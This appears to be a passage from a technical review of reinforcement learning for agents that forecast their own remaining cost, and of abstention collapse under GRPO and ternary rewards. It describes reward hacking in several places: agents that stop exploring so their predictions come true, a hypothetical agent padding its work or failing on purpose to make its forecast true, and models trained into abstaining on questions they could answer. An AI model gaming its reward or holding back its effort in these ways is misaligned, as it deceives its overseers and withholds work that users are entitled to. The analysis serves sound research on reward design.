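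Lin and colleagues chose the weights of 1.8 and 0.2 to discourage this outcome, but under GRPO the weights may have no effect. Each group of 16 answers concerns a single run, which either succeeded or failed, so all the rewards in a group have the same weight. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, cancels that weight. If the BAGEN code does the same, a reward of 2 for a correct "impossible" instead of 0.2 would produce practically the same updates.

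Which answer training favours depends on how often each answer earns a reward. Suppose that half of the answers in a group are "impossible" and the rest are ranges. When a run succeeds, one range in ten hits, and the ranges that hit are about equally tight. If the run failed, half of the answers earn the reward, and "impossible" gets an advantage of +1. If the run succeeded, only 5% of the answers earn anything. In a large group, "impossible" then gets an advantage of −0.23, the same as a range that misses. Training therefore makes "impossible" more likely on balance once the chance of failure exceeds 0.23/1.23, or about 19%. In groups of 16, the threshold is about 14%, because 44% of the groups from successful runs contain no hit and so provide no training signal.

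The designer could avoid both problems by adding a fixed bonus b to the score of any valid range on a run that succeeds, whether or not the range contains the actual cost. The best range stays the same, but the threshold becomes (b + V)/(b + V + w). With b = w = 1, it rises only from 53% to 62% as V improves from 0.15 to 0.6. The bonus would also remain effective after GRPO's division, because on a successful run every valid range would score higher than "impossible", even in a group where all the ranges miss. In the example above, "impossible" would become more likely only when the chance of failure was close to 50% or higher. Lin and colleagues did not test such a bonus. They instead used supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, which raises V and teaches the model to recognize failing runs.

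## Results of training agents to estimate their remaining cost

Lin and colleagues first asked existing models to forecast the cost of their own runs, then trained a small model to forecast better. After reinforcement learning, its ranges on the main task contained the true cost 47% of the time at best. That figure depends heavily on the reward and on the examples the model saw beforehand.

### Five untrained models on four tasks

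The first experiment used four tasks:

- In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the agent pushes two boxes to their targets within 2,500 tokens.
- In Search-R1, it answers questions by searching documents, within 3,500 tokens.
- In SWE-bench, it fixes real software problems reported on GitHub, within 160 turns.
- In Warehouse, it runs a simulated electronics distributor for 11 two-week turns, with limits on time, storage and spending.

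The models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Each completed 128 runs per task, or 64 on SWE-bench. Each model then received replays of its own runs, along with the resources used so far, and made a forecast after every turn except the last. Each model made about 2,200 to 3,900 forecasts in total, spread unevenly across tasks. Three models usually finished Search-R1 in about two turns, so they made only about 85 to 100 forecasts each on that task.

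| Task | Success rate | Coverage on successful runs | Highest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 33–72% | 7–44% | GPT-5.2 |
| Search-R1 | 35–76% | 0–37% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Sokoban | 7–56% | 9–46% | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Warehouse | not defined | 17–50% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Even without a nominal level, coverage of 50% or less is low for ranges meant to contain the true cost. Average scores on the three token tasks were mostly below 0.17, where 1 is a perfect forecast. One exception, Gemini's 0.313 on Sokoban, can't be right under the score's definition. A forecast that misses the true cost scores zero, so the average score can't exceed the coverage, which was 8.8%.

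Warehouse scores were much higher, between 0.48 and 0.70, but much of the answer could be worked out from the prompt. For runs that could meet their target, Lin and colleagues set the spending limit at 1.0 to 1.2 times what the run actually spent. If the limit is $1.1 million and the agent has spent $100,000, the final total must lie between about $917,000 and $1.1 million, so the remaining cost lies between about $817,000 and $1 million. Without forecasting anything, a model could use this pattern to give a range that always contained the true cost, with a tightness of about 0.8 early in the run.

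Models tended to underestimate costs in all 20 combinations of model and task, and the tendency was stronger in weaker models. This may be partly because costs are skewed. If most runs have low costs and a few have very high costs, a narrow range around the most likely cost will be too low more often than too high.

The models were also slow to recognize failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still gave a range more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Some of these ranges may have been reasonable, since giving a range makes sense when a run has a 70% chance of success, even if it later fails. The published results don't show how many runs at that stage went on to succeed.

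Models that were better at a task weren't reliably better at forecasting its cost. On Search-R1, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had better coverage, 36.5% against 23.1%. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35, but attach this figure to three different pairs of measures. They also say it covers 20 model–task pairs, although only 15 have a success rate, because Warehouse has none. The correlation between success and coverage, recalculated from their published results for those 15, is 0.44, but it falls to about zero without Qwen3-235B, which had the lowest success rate on all three tasks. Both recalculated figures are imprecise because there are so few pairs.

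### Fine-tuning on example forecasts

The main training experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and an easier version of Sokoban, with one box on a 6×6 grid. Lin and colleagues first trained the model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 794 example forecasts. They tested it on 380 others, half of them from runs that succeeded within the budget. The token counts came from an API and included hidden output, so the runs probably came from another model, whose cost Qwen was learning to forecast.

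Before training, the model was only 25.5% accurate at judging whether a run would succeed. Always giving the same answer would have scored 50%, so many of its answers were probably malformed. SFT raised accuracy to about 90%. Longer SFT made the model more likely to predict failure. Between the second and fifth passes through the data, the share of failing runs it recognized rose from about 75% to 87%, while the share of successful runs it recognized fell from almost 100% to about 94%.

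Lin and colleagues conclude that the model could already judge feasibility and needed only the right format. The length of a run could also explain much of the accuracy, because failed runs can continue until the budget runs out, which makes a long history a sign of failure. Comparing the model with a rule based only on the tokens already used would show how much the model had learned beyond this cue.

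For successful runs, the example answer was a range centred on the true remaining cost. Depending on the version of the training data, the range extended 10%, 30% or 50% of that cost on each side, or 100, 500 or 1,000 tokens. The training formula and the resulting rewards show that these amounts are half-widths, although the notes to the results label them full widths. The table shows selected results, including the average tightness of the hits, calculated from the published rewards.

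| Training | Coverage | Median error of midpoint | Tightness of hits | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 66% | 0.17 | 0.021 |
| SFT, ±10% | 26.3% | 45% | 0.80 | 0.277 |
| SFT, ±10%, then RL | 27.9% | 39% | 0.80 | 0.289 |
| SFT, ±30% | 37.4% | 54% | 0.37 | 0.210 |
| SFT, ±30%, then RL | 46.8% | 28% | 0.42 | 0.264 |
| SFT, ±100 tokens | 52.6% | 43% | 0.02 | 0.095 |
| SFT, ±100 tokens, then RL | 13.2% | 178% | 0.33 | 0.126 |
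| SFT, ±1,000 tokens | 89.5% | 170% | 0.00 | 0.087 |

SFT largely determined the width of the ranges and therefore their coverage. Training on the examples with the widest ranges gave coverage of about 90% or more, but the forecasts were almost useless. Judging from the errors, a typical successful run had a little over 200 tokens left, so a typical example answer was roughly 1–1,220. The midpoint of that range is almost three times the true number of tokens left, which explains the 170% error.

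The model trained on those examples earned a reward of 0.087, less than the 0.100 it would have earned by always answering "impossible" on this balanced test, even though it judged feasibility correctly 90% of the time and its ranges almost always contained the true value.

### Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning directly on the original model, once with a short reasoning field before the answer and once without. Both versions ended up answering "impossible" to every question. The previous section's calculation predicts this outcome for a model whose ranges rarely earn any reward.

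A third training run without SFT learned to give a single number instead of a range. The published reward gives no credit for such an answer, so a fault in the reward or in the code that read the answers probably caused it to be rewarded during training. Lin and colleagues discard the training run as invalid, but the model distinguished successful runs from failing ones 90.5% of the time, as well as the fine-tuned models did. Reinforcement learning alone can apparently teach this judgement if the model can easily earn a reward for some answer on feasible runs.

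Apart from this accident, they report results for only one reward. They varied the starting model and the strength of the penalty for drifting from it. The experiments therefore show that SFT prevented collapse under this reward, but not that every reward would need it.

SFT did not always produce useful ranges either. Lin and colleagues applied SFT and then GRPO in five further settings, and the reward rose in all of them. But Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, and Qwen2.5-7B on SWE-bench, had 0% coverage after training. These three models' rewards were almost exactly 0.2 times their accuracy, so essentially all of the reward came from correct "impossible" answers. Llama's reward of 0.155 implies that at least 77% of its test cases were failures, so always answering "impossible" would have matched or nearly matched its 79% accuracy.

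Results were better in the other two settings, with coverage reaching 57% on Search-R1 and 79% for spending in Warehouse, where the prompt may have revealed the range. The training carried over poorly to new tasks. Models trained on Sokoban and tested on Search-R1, or the reverse, kept only 17% to 36% of their reward, and their coverage was 0% to 10.5%.

### Why coverage stopped at 47%

The highest coverage among four reinforcement-learning runs on Sokoban was 47%. The model could achieve more, since supervised fine-tuning on examples with wide intervals gave 85% to 97%. Lin and colleagues attribute the 47% result to limited reasoning ability, but the reward, the initial interval widths and a shortage of correct intervals to learn from could also have kept coverage low.

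The reward favours low coverage in this experiment. The model with the highest reward, 0.289, had a coverage of only 28%. The errors of the model with 47% coverage show why more coverage wouldn't have increased the reward. A tenth of its midpoints were off by more than 88% of the true cost, so ranges around the same midpoints would need a half-width of about 88% of the true cost to cover 90% of cases. Ranges that wide would get no reward because their full width would exceed the true cost.

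The same pressure had a larger effect on the run that started from ranges of ±100 tokens. Reinforcement learning cut its coverage from 52.6% to 13.2% while its reward rose by a third. The median error rose to 178%, which must come from overestimates, because an estimate that is too low can't be off by more than 100%. The model had moved many of its ranges far above the typical cost. Dividing the width by the true cost causes this upward shift, which appears to be much stronger for a model that starts with ranges of a fixed width. A range 200 tokens wide earns almost nothing on a typical run, so the model gets more reward by aiming for high-cost runs, even though most of its ranges then miss.

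The starting widths mattered too. In the models that started from ±10% and ±30%, reinforcement learning barely changed the tightness of the hits and mainly improved where the ranges were centred. In the 47% model, the ranges that hit extended about 29% of the true cost on each side, and the median error of the midpoint was 28%. About half of its ranges should therefore hit, as they did. Lin and colleagues report no reinforcement learning from the ±500 or ±1,000 starts, so their results don't show whether training from there would have ended above 47%.

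A shortage of hits is a less convincing explanation for the average case, because almost every group of 16 sampled answers would contain a hit if each answer had an independent 37% chance of hitting. But the chance probably varies widely between questions. On some questions every sampled range may miss, and GRPO then gets no signal about where to place the range. This explanation fits the finding that training from ±30% roughly halved the median error but left the 90th-percentile error at about 87%.

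The same result would appear if those costs were impossible to predict from the log, or if the model were too weak to predict them. The published data can't distinguish between these explanations. Reporting the share of groups without a hit would help, as would training a larger model on the same runs. The data do show that the reward discouraged wider ranges and that the starting widths largely persisted, so the 47% hit rate is poor evidence about the model's reasoning. The test was also small, and the rise from 37.4% to 46.8% is 18 extra hits among 190 forecasts.

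### Stopping runs on "impossible"

A forecast of "impossible" can be used to stop a run. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each untrained model's runs at their first "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

These averages combine very different results:

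| Task | Tokens saved on failed runs | Mistaken "impossible" forecasts per model |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0–19% | 0–1 |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 0–7 |
| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 0 |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 50–189 |

Stopping early would have lost almost no successes on the three token tasks, but many in Warehouse, where GPT-5.2 gave 176 mistaken warnings. Each run had only ten forecasts, so these warnings must have affected at least 18 of the 64 runs that could meet their target. Stopping at the first warning would therefore have ended at least 28% of those runs. The published false-alarm rate for this case is only 13.8%, apparently because its denominator includes all forecasts, even those on failing runs.

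The savings also don't count the tokens used to forecast after every turn. These could cancel much of the benefit on Sokoban, where the whole budget is 2,500 tokens. A fixed cut-off might save a similar amount without any forecasts if few runs succeed after using most of their budget.

Once a system stops runs, its warnings are also harder to check, because nobody sees how the stopped runs would have ended. Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, address this problem for upper bounds on the number of steps an agent needs to succeed. A separate predictor gives the bound before the run starts, and the method raises or lowers later bounds according to past misses and hits.

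To learn from runs that would otherwise stop early, the method randomly chooses some to continue up to the bound. If a run that had a 20% chance of being chosen exceeds its bound, the miss counts five times, to account for similar unobserved misses. This weighting adds noise, which the method reduces by using an estimate of the chance of a miss. In tests on software repair and document search, the resulting bounds held close to the intended 90% of the time, while the predictor's raw bounds held too rarely. The guarantee is for the average over a sequence of tasks, so bounds could still fail more often on hard tasks. The results show that useful coverage can come from a source other than the agent's own reward.

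### Forecasts that change the run

Suppose an agent forecasts during a live run that it will need another 900–1,100 tokens, and receives a reward if it is right. It can earn the reward by forecasting well or by padding its reasoning until it has used 900 tokens. A forecast of "impossible" is even easier to make true, because the agent only has to give up.

Replay rules this out, although Lin and colleagues chose it mainly to separate the cost of forecasting from the cost of the task. They leave forecasting during live runs to future work.

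In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) studies agents rewarded for predictions that they can influence. Wang trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, mainly on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. At each step, the agent predicted features of its next observation, such as its location, and received a reward of 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy since the previous step. These rewards could total at most 0.1 over a run, compared with 10 for completing the task.

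Even so, prediction accuracy rose to 100% and task success fell to zero at all three model sizes. One collapsed agent repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21% for a healthy agent, and visited an average of 1.25 locations per run instead of 4.6. It had learned to make its surroundings predictable by doing almost nothing. The title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that tries to avoid surprise doesn't just stay in a dark room.

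The collapse came from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which scaled the small prediction rewards up to full strength in groups where every run failed. Reducing the factor from 0.1 to 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the division prevented it and gave a final success rate of 51.6%. The same training without a prediction reward reached 52.6%, so the predictions brought no measurable benefit.

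Wang also replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same variance. Success fell to 23.4%, about half the usual level, but the agent didn't get stuck at zero. The full collapse occurred only when the agent could raise the reward through its own behaviour. Removing the division after a collapse brought no recovery in 50 further training steps.

The study used one family of models, most variants had a single training run, and none of the agents forecast costs. The risk would also differ with the reward used by Lin and colleagues, because ranges earn nothing on failed runs. But in a live version, "impossible" would earn its reward whenever the agent failed, including when it failed on purpose. A large separate reward for completing the task would discourage this, but in groups where every run failed, GRPO would still scale the small reward for "impossible" up to a full-size training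 signal.

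## Fixed rewards for "I don't know" and the collapse into always abstaining

BAGEN rewards an answer of "impossible" only if the run fails. Most research on abstaining uses a simpler scheme that gives "I don't know" the same reward whatever the true answer is. The usual version is a ternary reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Training on this reward can greatly reduce wrong answers, but it sometimes produces a model that abstains on nearly every question.

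### TruthRL and the ternary reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on this reward with GRPO. They took the training questions from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions with retrieved web pages, and used a second language model to judge the answers. The table gives their CRAG results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the retrieved pages. Some shares are calculated from the published scores.

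| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| +1 if correct, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Ternary, abstain reward −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Ternary, abstain reward 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Ternary, abstain reward +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The standard ternary reward more than halved the wrong answers and raised the share of correct ones. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, the trained model abstained 84.5% of the time. Without retrieved pages, the gains came with a small drop in correct answers. Averaged over four benchmarks, the share of correct answers fell from 32.1% to 31.0% for Llama and from 22.7% to 18.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

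Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns r and a wrong answer earns −λ. By Chow's rule, the model should answer when its probability p of being correct satisfies

$$p > \frac{r+\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

| Abstain reward r | Penalty λ | Answer when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0% |
| −0.9 | 1 | 5% |
| −0.5 | 1 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| +0.5 | 1 | 75% |
| 0 | 4.5 | 82% |
| 0 | 9 | 90% |

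TruthRL's standard reward therefore implies a threshold of 50%. Its results only partly fit the formula. Raising the abstain reward from 0 to +0.5 replaced 6.1 points of correct answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones with abstentions. About 63% of the lost answers were correct, which is between the two thresholds of 50% and 75%, as the formula predicts. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 also removed answers, but only about 13% of them were correct. A model that followed the 25% threshold for a reward of −0.5 would already have abstained on most of those.

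Wei and colleagues prefer an abstain reward of 0 because it gave the highest truthfulness score, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. But that score equals the average ternary reward with r = 0, so the comparison favours the model trained with that reward. If each abstention counted for half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would outscore the one trained with 0, by 51.6 to 49.2.

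All of these studies use questions with a single correct answer, such as trivia and school mathematics. For intervals, a hit replaces the correct answer, and its reward must fall as the interval widens. If a hit earns the interval's tightness t instead of 1, the threshold becomes (r + λ)/(t + λ). With the ternary reward and a tightness of 0.4, an interval needs a 71% chance of a hit to be worth giving.

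### How one group of answers favours abstaining

GRPO compares abstaining with the other sampled answers, not with Chow's threshold. Suppose the model samples eight answers to a question, of which one is correct, five are wrong and two are abstentions. The average reward is −0.5.

| Answer | Number | Reward | Advantage before scaling | Advantage after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1 | +1.5 | +2.12 |
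| Wrong | 5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.71 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.71 |

The correct answer gets the largest advantage, but abstaining also gets a positive one when most of the group's answers are wrong, because its reward is then above the group average. Under the ternary reward, this happens whenever a group contains more wrong answers than correct ones.

Rewarding the correct answer to one question does little to help the model answer the next, but rewarding "I don't know" can make the model more likely to abstain on other questions too. Over thousands of questions, these small increases can add up, even on questions that the model would have answered correctly.

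As abstentions become more common, more groups also contain no correct answer. In the example, one answer in six is correct, so if six of the eight samples are answers, about 33% of groups contain no correct one. If only two are answers, the figure is 69%. A group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions always favours abstaining.

Eventually all eight samples for a question may be abstentions, which makes every advantage zero and stops learning from that question. If the model abstains 99% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight still contain an answer, but at 99.99%, fewer than one group in a thousand does.

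Interval predictions can start the same way. The untrained model in BAGEN gave ranges that contained the true cost 10.5% of the time. In a group with six such ranges and two abstentions, the chance that all six ranges miss is about 51% if the hits are independent.

In a pilot study reported in *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, abstentions soon disappeared and accuracy rose steadily. With the ternary reward, abstentions rose rapidly early in training while accuracy fell, which they call the abstention trap.

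They also sorted the sampled groups by the types of answer each contained, for Llama and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of questions. Among the groups that affect how often the model abstains, those with wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers were the most common early in training.

Their main results on Natural Questions are less extreme than the name suggests:

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
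|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama, 1 if correct and 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Llama, ternary | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Qwen, none | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen, 1 if correct and 0 otherwise | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Qwen, ternary | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |

Gao and colleagues write that ternary rewards often lead to abstaining on every question, but these two models still answered 46% and 17% of them, mostly correctly. They also earned a higher average ternary reward than the models that always answered (0.23 against 0.13 for Llama). However, training Llama without any credit for abstaining raised its accuracy by almost 18 points, so it could have learned to answer many of the questions that looked too hard at the start.

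### The collapse law

GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model, often called a KL penalty or anchor, can fail to stop a model from abstaining on everything, even if the model started out answering almost everything. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically why.

They treat the decision to answer as a gate. The model answers with probability P = σ(v), where σ is the sigmoid and v is a number that training adjusts. Let v₀ be its starting value, β the strength of the anchor and m = (1 + λ)p − λ the average reward for answering when abstaining earns 0. The training signal for v on one question is

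$$P(1-P)\,\big[\,m-\beta\,(v-v_0)\,\big].$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward and the second from the anchor. Both are multiplied by P(1 − P), which goes to zero as the model stops answering. The anchor's pull towards answering therefore disappears along with the reward's effect.

As an example, take λ = 4.5, a question that the model gets right 30% of the time (so m = −2.85), a starting model that answers 88% of the time, and β = 0.01:

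| Probability of answering | Push from the reward | Pull from the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.71 | +0.005 |
| 1% | −0.028 | +0.0007 |
| 0.01% | −0.0003 | +0.00001 |

The pull always stays below 4% of the push. Abstaining on every question also incurs only a small penalty of this kind. For the same starting model, the penalty is β × ln(1/0.12), or about 0.02 points per question, while abstaining avoids an expected loss of 2.5 points.

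On this question, abstaining is the right decision. A collapse means that the model also abstains on questions it would answer well, and the theory needs three conditions for that:

- Answering everything loses reward on average, so the model's mean accuracy is below Chow's threshold.
- Abstaining is one of the actions that the model samples during training.
- The gates for different questions depend on a shared confidence signal with a limited range, plus a common offset.

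If every question had its own gate, training with a weak anchor would approach Chow's rule, but the common offset links easy and hard questions. In a simulation by Che and colleagues, the model got half of the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. With λ = 4.5, answering earns 0.45 on average on an easy question and loses 3.4 on a hard one. Lowering the offset reduces answering on both, and early in training this raises the reward on hard questions far more than it lowers the reward on easy ones. With the clearest confidence signal they tested, the best policy would have answered 47% of the questions. The trained gate answered none, even in a version that answered whenever the gate favoured answering.

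The shared factor determines the speed of the collapse. Near total abstention, P is small, so v falls at a rate proportional to P. Since P is then close to eᵛ, P falls at a rate proportional to P². Therefore, 1/P grows in proportion to the training time t, and P shrinks like 1/t. The average reward starts out negative and rises towards zero at about the same rate. The theorem allows for logarithmic factors and covers a limited period of training. The reward curve shows steady improvement even though the model is approaching the score it would get for never answering.

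In theory the model can escape this collapse, because the remaining losses on hard questions eventually shrink enough for the gains on easy ones to matter. But if the confidence signal is limited, the time needed to escape grows exponentially with how much the signal has to strengthen.

### What GRPO's scaling does to the penalty

When answers are rare, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the confidence threshold for answering. Suppose a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one answer. After scaling, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty λ is 1, 4.5 or 9. The penalty therefore has no effect in such groups, and the threshold moves to 50%.

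For a question with a 70% chance of a correct answer and λ = 4.5, answering loses 0.65 points on average, so the reward favours abstaining every time. Training makes answering less likely while answers are common, as it should, but makes it more likely again once most groups contain at most one answer. The probability of answering therefore settles at a low, nonzero level that depends on group size.

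Some training systems discard groups in which all the rewards are equal and sample new ones. This speeds up each update, but Che and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the reward's expected contribution to the update per sampled answer, because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing.

### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues first trained only a small gate on top of a frozen language model, which let them calculate the relevant quantities exactly. The theory predicts that the training push grows as the answer probability raised to the power 0.5 with GRPO's scaling and to the power 1 without it. They measured exponents of 0.51 and 0.95, respectively.

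They then trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. The model had to begin each response with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read its probability of answering directly. They used a training method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that this scaling couldn't cause the collapse.

On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten updates in all three runs. The model could still answer these questions correctly 94% to 97% of the time when forced to.

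A control experiment removed the reward signal from the hard training questions and changed nothing else. The median stayed at 1.000 throughout, which is good evidence that the hard questions caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. In the collapsed model, the reward and the anchor both provided practically no training signal, as predicted.

A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed by the tenth update. It stayed collapsed for about 6,000 updates, longer than most training runs would last. It then recovered, but its mean probability of answering reached only 0.65.

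The experiments leave out much of ordinary practice. The researchers chose the mixture of questions so that answering everything would lose reward, and the model had to choose between answering and abstaining in its first token, before any reasoning. They did not test refusals in free text, and their theorems don't fully cover a standard language model, which uses the same parameters for making that choice and for answering.

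Removing the scaling also didn't prevent this collapse, because the unscaled reward already favoured abstaining on most questions. Removing it did prevent the collapse in Wang's experiments with agents rewarded for predictions, where the scaling had inflated a tiny reward.

### Changing the abstain reward

If models followed Chow's rule, a designer could set the acceptance rate by adjusting the abstain reward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with TruthRL's method in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with abstain rewards of −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 and 0 on each of three sets of factual questions.

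When the reward for abstaining was −1, the same as for a wrong answer, the models answered almost everything. At −0.9, the acceptance rate dropped abruptly. Raising the reward further had little effect, and not always in the expected direction, even though the threshold rises from 5% to 50% over this range.

GRPO's scaling probably explains this. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the size of the gap between the rewards for wrong answers and abstentions doesn't affect the advantages in a group that contains only those two. With six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 whether it earns −0.9 or 0. If it earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, all the advantages are zero. The exact abstain reward matters only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

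Zhang and colleagues also compared abstain rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for three models on the same three sets of questions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the acceptance rate varied by at most five points across the three rewards. In the ninth, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on PopQA, a higher abstain reward led the model to answer more questions, and the acceptance rate rose from 38% to 46%.

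These models had not collapsed completely. With an abstain reward of 0, acceptance rates ranged from about 20% on PopQA to 90% on TriviaQA, whose questions are easier for these models. Acceptance rates varied with question difficulty but hardly changed with the abstain reward. In TruthRL's own experiment, the same three rewards changed the acceptance rate by 18 points, from 85% to 66%. That experiment used retrieved pages and a different benchmark, and the published results don't show which difference mattered.

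### Changing the penalty for wrong answers

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) kept the abstain reward at 0 and varied the penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school math problems, using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were correct.

If p is this average accuracy, answering everything breaks even when the penalty is

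$$\lambda^*=\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is about 2.3 here. Above this critical penalty, the average group favours abstaining. It is the same boundary as the first condition in the collapse law, and none of their runs with a smaller penalty collapsed.

| Penalty, approximate | Multiple of the critical penalty | Accuracy needed to break even | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 1.25 | 75% | kept answering (one run) |
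| 9 | 4 | 90% | at most 3% of problems answered (two runs) |

(The penalties are calculated from the published reward ratios.) Even at the larger penalty, under Chow's rule the model should answer any problem it solves more than 90% of the time. If the model can recognize its easy problems, abstaining on nearly everything is therefore more cautious than the reward justifies.

The run at 2.9 did not collapse, although its penalty was above the critical value. Bottman and Oblomkov's explanation for such cases is that the model gradually abstains more often, but also learns to solve more problems from the answers it still gives. If its accuracy passes the break-even point while answers are still common, the model recovers. Accuracy needed to rise by about 5 points in the first case and 20 in the second.

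They tested this explanation on related tasks, in which an unproved claim earned a guaranteed reward, much as an abstention does. In a control, they rewarded the risky answer at random, as often as the starting model would have earned the reward, so the model gained nothing by improving. In nine pairs of runs below the break-even point, five of the nine runs with the real reward avoided collapse, while all nine with the random reward collapsed. They did not run this control for "I don't know", so the explanation remains plausible but untested for abstaining.

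### Why TruthRL's models kept answering

TruthRL's success is consistent with the collapse law because its penalty was small and its questions were fairly easy with the retrieved pages. With λ = 1, answering and abstaining earn the same average reward when half of the model's answers are correct. Llama started at 53% on CRAG, so answering everything already earned slightly more than abstaining, and training could raise its accuracy further. Che and colleagues point out that a penalty of 1 also makes the distortion from GRPO's scaling harmless, since the effective penalty in sparse groups is 1 anyway.

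Putting TruthRL's results beside those from KARL shows how much the starting accuracy may matter:

| Model and questions | Correct share of answers before training | Abstained after ternary training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG with retrieval | 56% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG with retrieval | 53% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 41% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 34% | 83% |

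A good policy would also abstain more on harder questions, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that the last two models were caught in a trap. Starting below 50% also doesn't guarantee a total collapse. Zhang and colleagues used the same ternary reward on Natural Questions, and Llama ended up abstaining on only 23% of questions and Qwen on 49%, so other details of training clearly matter too.

The timing of the decision could be one such detail. TruthRL prompts the model to reason before it answers or abstains, which could let it separate easy questions from hard ones. The models in the collapse-law experiments had to choose between answering and abstaining in their first token. Nobody has yet compared the two formats with everything else held equal.

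TruthRL itself collapsed when Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers with a rule-based check, which they blame for giving a cruder training signal. Judging by the published scores, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and gave essentially no correct answers. A strict check could reject correct answers that are worded differently, which would have the same effect as harder questions. If 55% of answers are correct but the check rejects a third of those, the model earns the reward for a correct answer only 37% of the time, well below the break-even point.

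A program can check whether an interval contains the true value without judging wording. But an answer in the wrong format or unit counts as a miss, so a model that hasn't learned the format yet can have a low hit rate even when its estimates are good.

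## Remedies for abstention collapse

A model can collapse into always abstaining when "I don't know" earns a higher reward than most of the answers it currently samples. Researchers have tried to prevent this in four ways: adjusting the abstention reward for each question, asking for a confidence level instead of an abstention, stating the penalty for an error in the prompt, and leaving abstention out of training. The experiments below use questions with a single correct answer, so we have to calculate how well most of these remedies would work for intervals.

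### An abstain reward for each question

GRPO already samples several answers to each question, and these give an estimate of how hard the question is for the model. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) base this estimate on p̂, the share of correct answers among the samples that did not abstain. They argue that abstaining should earn a reward of 1 − 2p̂, which is +1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed.

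This looks as if it would change which questions the model should decline, but it doesn't. If an answer is correct with probability p, it earns 2p − 1 on average, and the ternary reward's threshold is 50%. Under the new reward, abstaining is better when

$$1-2p > 2p-1,$$

which again means p below 50%. Only the margin changes, from 1 − 2p to twice that. The derivation in effect counts the same comparison twice, because 1 − 2p is already what the model gains by abstaining for a reward of 0.

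TIAR keeps the ternary reward and adds 1 − 2p̂ to each abstention's advantage after GRPO's scaling. In a group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, this raises the advantage of abstaining from +0.71 to +1.37. With five correct answers and one wrong one, it lowers the advantage from −0.71 to −1.37. TIAR therefore strengthens the incentive in both directions, including the incentive to abstain on the hard questions that can start a collapse. If all eight samples abstain, p̂ is undefined and TIAR adds nothing.

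Pan and colleagues also tried putting 1 − 2p̂ directly into the reward. In the first example, this raises the group's average and cuts the correct answer's advantage from 2.12 to 1.54. Average accuracy fell by 0.76 points compared with the ternary reward. The abstention F1 score, which combines the share of abstentions that were warranted with the share of unanswerable questions the model declined, rose by only 0.15 points.

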